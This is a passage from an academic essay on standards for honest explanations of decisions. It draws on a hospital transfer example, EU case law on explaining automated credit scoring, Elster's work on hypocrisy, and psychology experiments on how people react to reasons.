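Requiring people to give reasons could also be useful by changing what they decide, even if the reasons they write down are not their own. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation that judges who have to write out their reasons will think harder and follow legal rules more strictly. Earlier researchers had studied whether giving reasons protects judges from cognitive biases. Katz and Zamir designed four preregistered experiments to test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule in "hard cases", where the rule supports one outcome and fairness to the parties supports another.

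Katz and Zamir also tested whether one decision influences the next. One sequence began with a court that had departed from the rule in a hard case, then moved to a case in which the rule and fairness agreed. The other began with a court that had followed the rule in an easy case, then moved to a hard one. They examined how giving reasons changed the precedent's influence in each sequence.

Experiments of this kind could test the externalist's claim that having to find a respectable reason restrains people. But a change in decisions would not show that the written reasons had produced the new decisions. Following the rule more often is also not always an improvement, since a hard case is by definition one in which the rule seems unfair.

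Results may also depend heavily on who takes part. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the same simulated case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools, varying the law and how sympathetic a party was. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. The groups were small and the study used a single case, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge who cites the law has told us why she decided as she did.

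### Explaining a decision that a computer made

European data protection law has had to define an honest explanation for decisions that may have no human motive behind them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, which found her not creditworthy enough.

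Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The score disclosed to CK indicated that her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It would not be enough for the company to give her a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because she would not be able to understand either. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, says it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company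 thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

CK needs to know the actual basis of the decision because European law also gives her a right to contest the decision. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had looked through her records afterwards and found a genuine reason to doubt her credit, such as an old unpaid bill. That might satisfy an externalist. But if she proved that she had paid the bill, the system would still give her the same score. She would have wasted her effort, as Daniel would if he recruited a friend to the ward.

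The word "actually" makes this right stricter than the own-reasons standard, which allows for an explainer's honest mistakes. If Dun & Bradstreet sincerely misdescribed its own system, CK would still not have received an explanation of the procedure the company applied. This is reasonable to demand of a company that can inspect its software and records, but it would be much harsher to demand the same accuracy of Ruth's memory of why she refused. The provision concerns automated decisions, so it would not help Daniel.

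### What the choice of standard depends on

Courts required the actual reasons from Ross, who made his decision alone, and they accept any good reason for a law passed by Congress. But the number of people deciding doesn't explain why courts accept any good reason for a trial judge's ruling, or why they required Virginia's actual reasons. A trial judge's legal conclusions don't involve discretion, so an appeals court can check them for itself. Virginia had to give its actual reasons because of the danger of prejudice, and the need to contest a decision explains much of CK's case.

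Even together, these considerations do not predict every result. In 2018, a year before the census ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a presidential proclamation that restricted travel from several mostly Muslim countries. A single person, the president, had made the decision. He had very wide discretion and had publicly called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. In an opinion also written by Roberts, the Court accepted that the policy could rest on national security. It gave great weight to the president's authority over immigration and security, which has little to do with whether his explanation was sincere.

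Ruth made her decision alone, and Daniel may want to contest it. If the staffing rule leaves her no choice, a senior manager reviewing the decision could treat her like the trial judge and uphold the refusal without asking what she was thinking. If the rule allows exceptions, the manager would need to know how Ruth used her discretion, and a good reason she never considered would not show that.

But reviewing a refusal is a different task from explaining it to Daniel. Courts accept substitute reasons partly because motives are hard to prove and expensive to investigate, and because elected officials have powers that judges should not take over. These are arguments against putting Ruth through an inquiry, but they do not help her decide what to tell Daniel, since she already knows that she refused him out of dislike.

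## What the explanation is worth to the person who receives it

Ruth explains her refusal once, but Daniel may go on using what she says for months. He can use it to

- check whether the refusal was justified,
- contest it,
- predict how she will decide next time,
- learn what he would have to change,
- judge her.

The recipient may also want an explanation as a sign of respect, whatever he does with it. The same explanation can serve some of these purposes and fail others, so people who defend different standards sometimes disagree only because they have different purposes in mind.

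### What each use requires

To check whether the refusal was justified, Daniel needs a reason that justifies it. An explanation that meets the externalist standard gives him one, as long as the standard requires a sufficient reason. If the staffing rule forbade the transfer, hearing about Ruth's grudge would not help him check. Her beliefs become useful when he cannot check for himself. Suppose the rule requires "safe cover" instead of a fixed number of nurses, and only someone who has run a ward can say how many that takes. Daniel then has to rely on Ruth's judgment, so he needs her to meet the belief standard. If she is bluffing, he has no grounds for thinking she is right, even if she is.

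What Daniel needs to know to contest the refusal depends on whom he has to convince. If an appeal panel considers only whether the rules forbade the transfer, an explanation that meets the externalist standard tells him what to argue, or that an appeal isn't worth making. If the hospital also forbids managers to punish nurses for complaining, his best argument may be about Ruth's own reason. He also needs to know her reason if he hopes to change her mind. But even an explanation that meets the own-reasons standard may not tell him enough. Suppose Ruth refused because of both the staffing rule and a shortage of specialist nurses, either of which would have been enough, and she mentions only the rule. If Daniel shows that the rule does not apply, she will still refuse. He would argue better if he knew every consideration that could keep the refusal in place, but none of the three standards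 requires her to list them.

Ruth's own reason is also the best guide to the next decision, but only if she makes that decision and is right about what her reason was. The own-reasons standard therefore suits people who will face the same decision-maker again. If Ruth leaves and a stranger takes over the ward, the staffing rule will help Daniel more than the history of an old grudge, so the externalist standard suits people who will face the same rules under someone else. The manager also affects what Daniel should change. Under a new manager he should look for another nurse to join the ward, but under Ruth he might do better to ask for a mediator or find a job elsewhere.

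Judging Ruth requires knowing her own reasons, because the rulebook cannot show whether she deserves blame. But her account of those reasons is least reliable here, since this is where she has the most to gain by giving a false answer. Daniel may learn more from records of past transfers. If he knew only that she met the belief standard, he would know that she does not cite rules she thinks inapplicable, but he would learn little about how she treats nurses who have complained about her.

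It is harder to tell which standard respect favours. Schwartzman points out that publishing reasons treats people as able to assess them. This seems to favour the belief standard, since Ruth gives Daniel a reason she thinks is good. But it is hardly respectful to invite Daniel to argue with that reason if his argument cannot change her decision.

The own-reasons standard does not guarantee respect either. "I refused because I can't stand you" may be honest, but it is an insult. To treat Daniel with respect, Ruth apparently needs a reason that she believes is good and is actually acting on. If she has no such reason, more careful wording cannot make up for it, and she would have to reconsider the decision.

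### Daniel applies again

A month later, two new nurses have joined the ward and it now meets minimum staffing. Daniel has been waiting for this, and turned down a job at another hospital because he expected to change wards soon. He applies again, and Ruth refuses, this time citing continuity of care.

Her first explanation gave him accurate information about the first refusal. The rule did forbid the transfer, and an appeal under the rules would have failed. But the explanation misled him about the second application, because he thought understaffing was the obstacle.

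| What Ruth could have said the first time | What Daniel would have thought of the first refusal | What he would have expected a month later |
|---|---|---|
| The staffing rule forbids it | Justified, correctly | A transfer, wrongly |
| The rule forbids it, and I also have a private reason | Justified, correctly | Possibly another refusal, without knowing why |
| I'm refusing because you complained about me | Probably unjustified, wrongly | Another refusal, correctly |
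| The rule forbids it, and I'm also refusing because you complained about me | Justified, though she had a bad motive | Another refusal, correctly |

The third answer meets the own-reasons standard and would have saved him the month, but it would have misled him about the rules. If he had heard only about the complaint, he might have appealed on the ground that the rules allowed his transfer, and lost. He needed to hear about both the rule and the complaint.

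Sincerity alone would not have protected Daniel, who would have turned down the same job even if Ruth had honestly believed that the rule was her reason. He didn't need to know all her reasons, only whether she would release him once the ward had enough nurses.

An externalist can reply that the second refusal is a separate decision. Continuity of care is unlikely to be a sufficient reason for it, so Daniel can complain that Ruth has not justified it. This is right and gives him a good argument for an appeal. But he turned down a job because of what she said the first time, and this argument does not get it back for him.

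The externalist could also blame Daniel for jumping to a conclusion. A rule that forbids transfers during a shortage does not require managers to grant them afterwards, and it would have been prudent for Daniel to ask, "So will you let me go once we have the staff?" Still, when people ask why they cannot have something and hear of one obstacle, they usually assume that removing it will help, and Ruth knew enough to correct him.

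### Whether Ruth has bound herself

Perhaps Daniel got something else from the first explanation, because he can now hold Ruth to what she said. Summers defended rationalizing partly for this reason, but his argument depended on people wanting to live up to the reasons they give themselves. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer offers an argument that doesn't require this.

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Schauer argues that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Ruth's decision is about one nurse in one month, but her reason applies to any nurse on a ward below minimum staffing. By giving it, she commits herself to refusing other nurses in the same position unless there is a stronger consideration. She may not have thought about those cases, and she may not welcome some of them. Such commitments give people with power a motive to avoid explaining themselves. A jury normally gives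 no reasons for its verdict, so nobody can use its reasons to argue about the next case.

Ruth incurs this commitment by what she says, whatever moved her. An externalist should therefore welcome the argument.

Ruth has committed herself to refusing transfers when the ward is short of nurses, but not to granting them when it is fully staffed, so she can refuse Daniel again without contradicting herself. Holding her to the rule when her friend asks to leave would not get Daniel off the ward. Her commitment would have helped him if she had said that understaffing was the only obstacle, or promised to release him once it ended. She encouraged him to assume that it was the only obstacle, but she can disown that assumption more easily than she could a promise.

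### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that people can bind themselves even by stating principles they do not believe in. Speakers who care only about their own interests may still have to argue in impartial terms, and he thinks this can affect what they do as well as what they say. He calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies the idea to the making of Italy's constitution.

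Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) identifies two constraints on people who disguise their motives from others or from themselves. Under the consistency constraint, they face a penalty if someone catches them giving inconsistent justifications. Under the imperfection constraint, they face one if their justifications are too blatantly self-serving. They therefore cannot cite whatever suits them best at each moment, and they act differently than they would if they didn't try to disguise their motives.

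Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, describes how Yale officials in the 1920s wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but were unwilling to announce a quota because of a recent scandal at Harvard. They instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy could also help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee or hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, so it was difficult to accuse the university of religious discrimination.

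The pretext had some value for the applicant from Milwaukee, who might have done worse under an open quota. It had much less for a Jewish applicant from New York. He could learn which policy the university applied, and perhaps predict how it would treat his younger brother, but he would not learn that officials had chosen the policy to keep out people like him. A clerk who rejected him might have given her own reason honestly, if she applied the policy without knowing its purpose. When one person makes a rule and another applies it, a recipient may have to ask for both people's reasons.

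Yale's policy also illustrates why a false reason is more convincing when it doesn't match the real motive too closely. Elster imagines rich people who campaign for tax cuts for all the rich and nobody else, arguing that everybody will eventually benefit. Listeners are likely to be suspicious, so the campaigners may do better by proposing cuts for some rich people and some poorer ones, even though they would gain less. Similarly, if Ruth wants the ward to believe that she cares about staffing, she may sometimes have to refuse a nurse she likes. That nurse's colleagues may then get more equal treatment, even though Ruth is still not impartial.

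Elster suggested testing part of this idea by offering people a choice of fairness principles, some matching their interests perfectly and others only moderately, and seeing whether they avoid the perfect match. That would show whether people reduce their claims to look fair, but not how much the people on the other side gain, which is what matters to Daniel.

The constraints also depend on what listeners care about. Elster points out that speakers need consistency to fool others but not to persuade them. Someone with no stake in the dispute may accept a good argument from a person she knows to be selfish and inconsistent. This is awkward for an externalist who hopes hypocrisy will restrain people. Suppose a personnel officer asks only whether Ruth had a good reason to refuse Daniel. If Ruth has treated other nurses differently, that is evidence about her motive, which the officer has decided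 not to consider.

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster adds that self-serving appeals to the public interest are "parasitic on genuine appeals". If nobody were moved by the public interest, nobody would gain anything by invoking it. Ruth benefits from citing the rule partly because other managers cite it sincerely. If everyone stopped caring whether managers meant what they said, she would have less reason to appear sincere.

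The externalist has an answer when a rule leaves no discretion. If Ruth lets a friend transfer during a shortage, the personnel officer can object that the transfer broke the rule and need not mention Ruth's motives. The externalist has more difficulty with a reason such as continuity of care, because Ruth can weigh it differently for different nurses. Her inconsistency may then be the best evidence that she was not weighing it at all.

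Being bound by one's words can also make decisions worse. The delegates who drafted the American Constitution in 1787 met in secret. One of them, James Madison, later said that if they had committed themselves in public, they would have thought consistency required them to keep their positions, whereas in private they could give way to a better argument. Elster thinks secrecy also has a drawback, since delegates in private have less need to argue in terms of the public good and can more easily bargain for their own interests.

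### How to escape a stated reason

People can often avoid applying a principle without openly abandoning it. In an example from Neblo, a farmer opposes many government programmes because he thinks the federal government should not micromanage the economy, but he supports subsidies for producing ethanol, which he would receive. He explains that protecting the environment is too important to leave to the market. His two positions are consistent, but people who wanted the other programmes could probably have found equally good exceptions, and he did not accept theirs.

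Ruth can do the same after citing continuity of care. Suppose she refuses Daniel and then releases a friend, explaining that the friend's patients stay only a few days and hardly get to know their nurses. This might be true, and a fair manager might draw the same distinction. Lawyers often distinguish cases without being hypocrites. Daniel could ask whether Ruth had ever mentioned how long patients stay before her friend applied, and whether she would apply the same distinction to a nurse she disliked.

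She could also drop continuity of care and find another reason. Elster, in an earlier passage on wage bargaining that he quotes in *Alchemies of the Mind*, estimates that the number of plausible-sounding norms is "certainly well into three figures". He thinks a group would have to be unlucky or inept not to find one that supported its claim to a larger share. If somebody does catch Ruth being inconsistent, she can still avoid the subject, present her inconsistency as a good thing, or retract what she said earlier. *The Reasonableness Of Retracting A Standpoint In A Political Interview* (2010) describes politicians responding in these ways.

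Still, the more decisions Ruth makes, the harder it is to find a principle that fits them all. Suppose she could choose from 128 plausible principles, and each transfer decision she makes is inconsistent with half of those that remain. After one decision 64 would still fit, and after seven only one would. These figures are invented, and in practice she can always add an exception to a principle. But a principle with several exceptions that all help her friends is the kind of close fit that arouses suspicion.

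A single explanation, given privately to one nurse, therefore binds Ruth very little. It would bind her more if the hospital kept a list of transfer decisions and reasons that nurses could read, and if someone compared the entries and complained about inconsistencies. Neblo makes a similar point about politics, where principles may come up repeatedly. He thinks speakers can easily explain away differences between cases, and that any restraining effect depends on whether listeners are willing to challenge the speakers' motives and consistency. The externalist standard discourages such challenges.

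### How people react to explanations

The question so far has been whether an explanation is useful to Daniel. Psychologists have more often studied the separate questions of whether people accept explanations and how they feel about them.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people who were about to use a university photocopier to let them go first. The experimenters either gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

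| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The second row suggests that not just any reason will do, though people often cite the first row to show the opposite. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference, and being in a rush helped only somewhat. Each group had only roughly 15 to 25 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

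In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment and questioned whether people had stopped thinking even about small favours. They were less willing to give way when the reason cited was something the person asking could have controlled, which suggests they were listening to the content. Langer and her colleagues disputed Folkes's interpretation, but neither side's results imply that Daniel, who has much more at stake than someone waiting for a photocopier, would accept an empty reason for losing a transfer.

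Even the experimenters who said they were in a rush were asking because it was their job, so their reason was a pretext too. It worked better than no reason because people believed it. An experiment like this can show that a relevant reason is more persuasive than an empty one, but not that people benefit from hearing the true reason.

Research on managers comes closer to Ruth's case. *Causal Accounts and Managing Organizational Conflict* (Bies, Shapiro and Cummings, 1988) studied how employees reacted when a boss refused a request and blamed circumstances. It found that claiming mitigating circumstances was not enough by itself. Employees responded better when they thought the boss had given adequate reasoning and was sincere.

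This is some evidence that recipients care about sincerity, as critics of the externalist standard would expect. But the study measured *perceived* sincerity, so a convincing liar would score well and an honest manager who mumbled might score badly. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because existing anger may have led employees to judge their boss insincere. Nor does the finding help us choose between the own-reasons standard and the belief standard, since a boss can seem sincere to Daniel by believing that the rule is sufficient, even if it did not motivate her.

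*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they responded by cooperating, retaliating or withdrawing. The benefits were greater after unfavourable outcomes, and greater for excuses than for justifications. A manager who offers an excuse denies full responsibility for the outcome, while one who offers a justification accepts responsibility but says she had good grounds.

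"The staffing rule forbids it" works as an excuse. It would make Ruth look better than "I decided that the ward needs you more", although the second explanation would give Daniel someone to argue with. On average, people seem to respond best to explanations that leave the decision-maker least answerable. If Ruth really had no choice, the excuse is accurate and Daniel should hear it. But the meta-analysis gives managers a reason to offer excuses whether or not they had a choice, a temptation that officials also faced when they said the law required them to end DACA.

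More recently, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The results suggested that an empty explanation could produce about as much trust as a real one. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment was very small and the choice of a meal matters little. If the result holds up, however, people's trust in an explanation is a poor measure of how much they have learned from it.

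### Satisfying people and serving them

Managers have good reasons to care whether people are satisfied. *Social Accounts in Conflict Situations*, a review of research on explanations in disputes, concludes that explanations can be an effective way to manage conflict. Daniel benefits too, since he may sleep better and work more easily with Ruth if he is less angry. He might also prefer not to know about her grudge against him.

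But an explanation can satisfy the person who receives it because it keeps him from asking further questions. Daniel was satisfied with the staffing rule, so he did not ask whether Ruth would release him later, and he turned down the other job. If she had told him she was punishing him for his complaint, he would have been furious, but he could have accepted the job or reported her. The staffing rule would still have scored higher than the truth on any measure of how fair he thought she had been.

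Schwartzman notes that defenders of judicial candour often appeal to practical benefits, such as better guidance for litigants and more public trust, but he warns that these claims rest on speculative judgments about the facts. The two benefits can also conflict. If Ruth had told Daniel the truth, he would have had better guidance but would have justifiably trusted her less.

Researchers could measure more directly whether explanations serve people. They could refuse participants something, give some of them the reason that determined the refusal and others a good reason that did not, and then let everyone change whatever they liked and apply again. The number of successful second applications would show how much each explanation helped people learn what to change. Participants could also rate the explanation before they learned the second result. If those given the merely good reason were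 just as satisfied but succeeded less often, the experiment would have reproduced Daniel's month. It would also need a group who reapplied to a new decision-maker who followed the published rules, because the merely good reason might be more useful to them.
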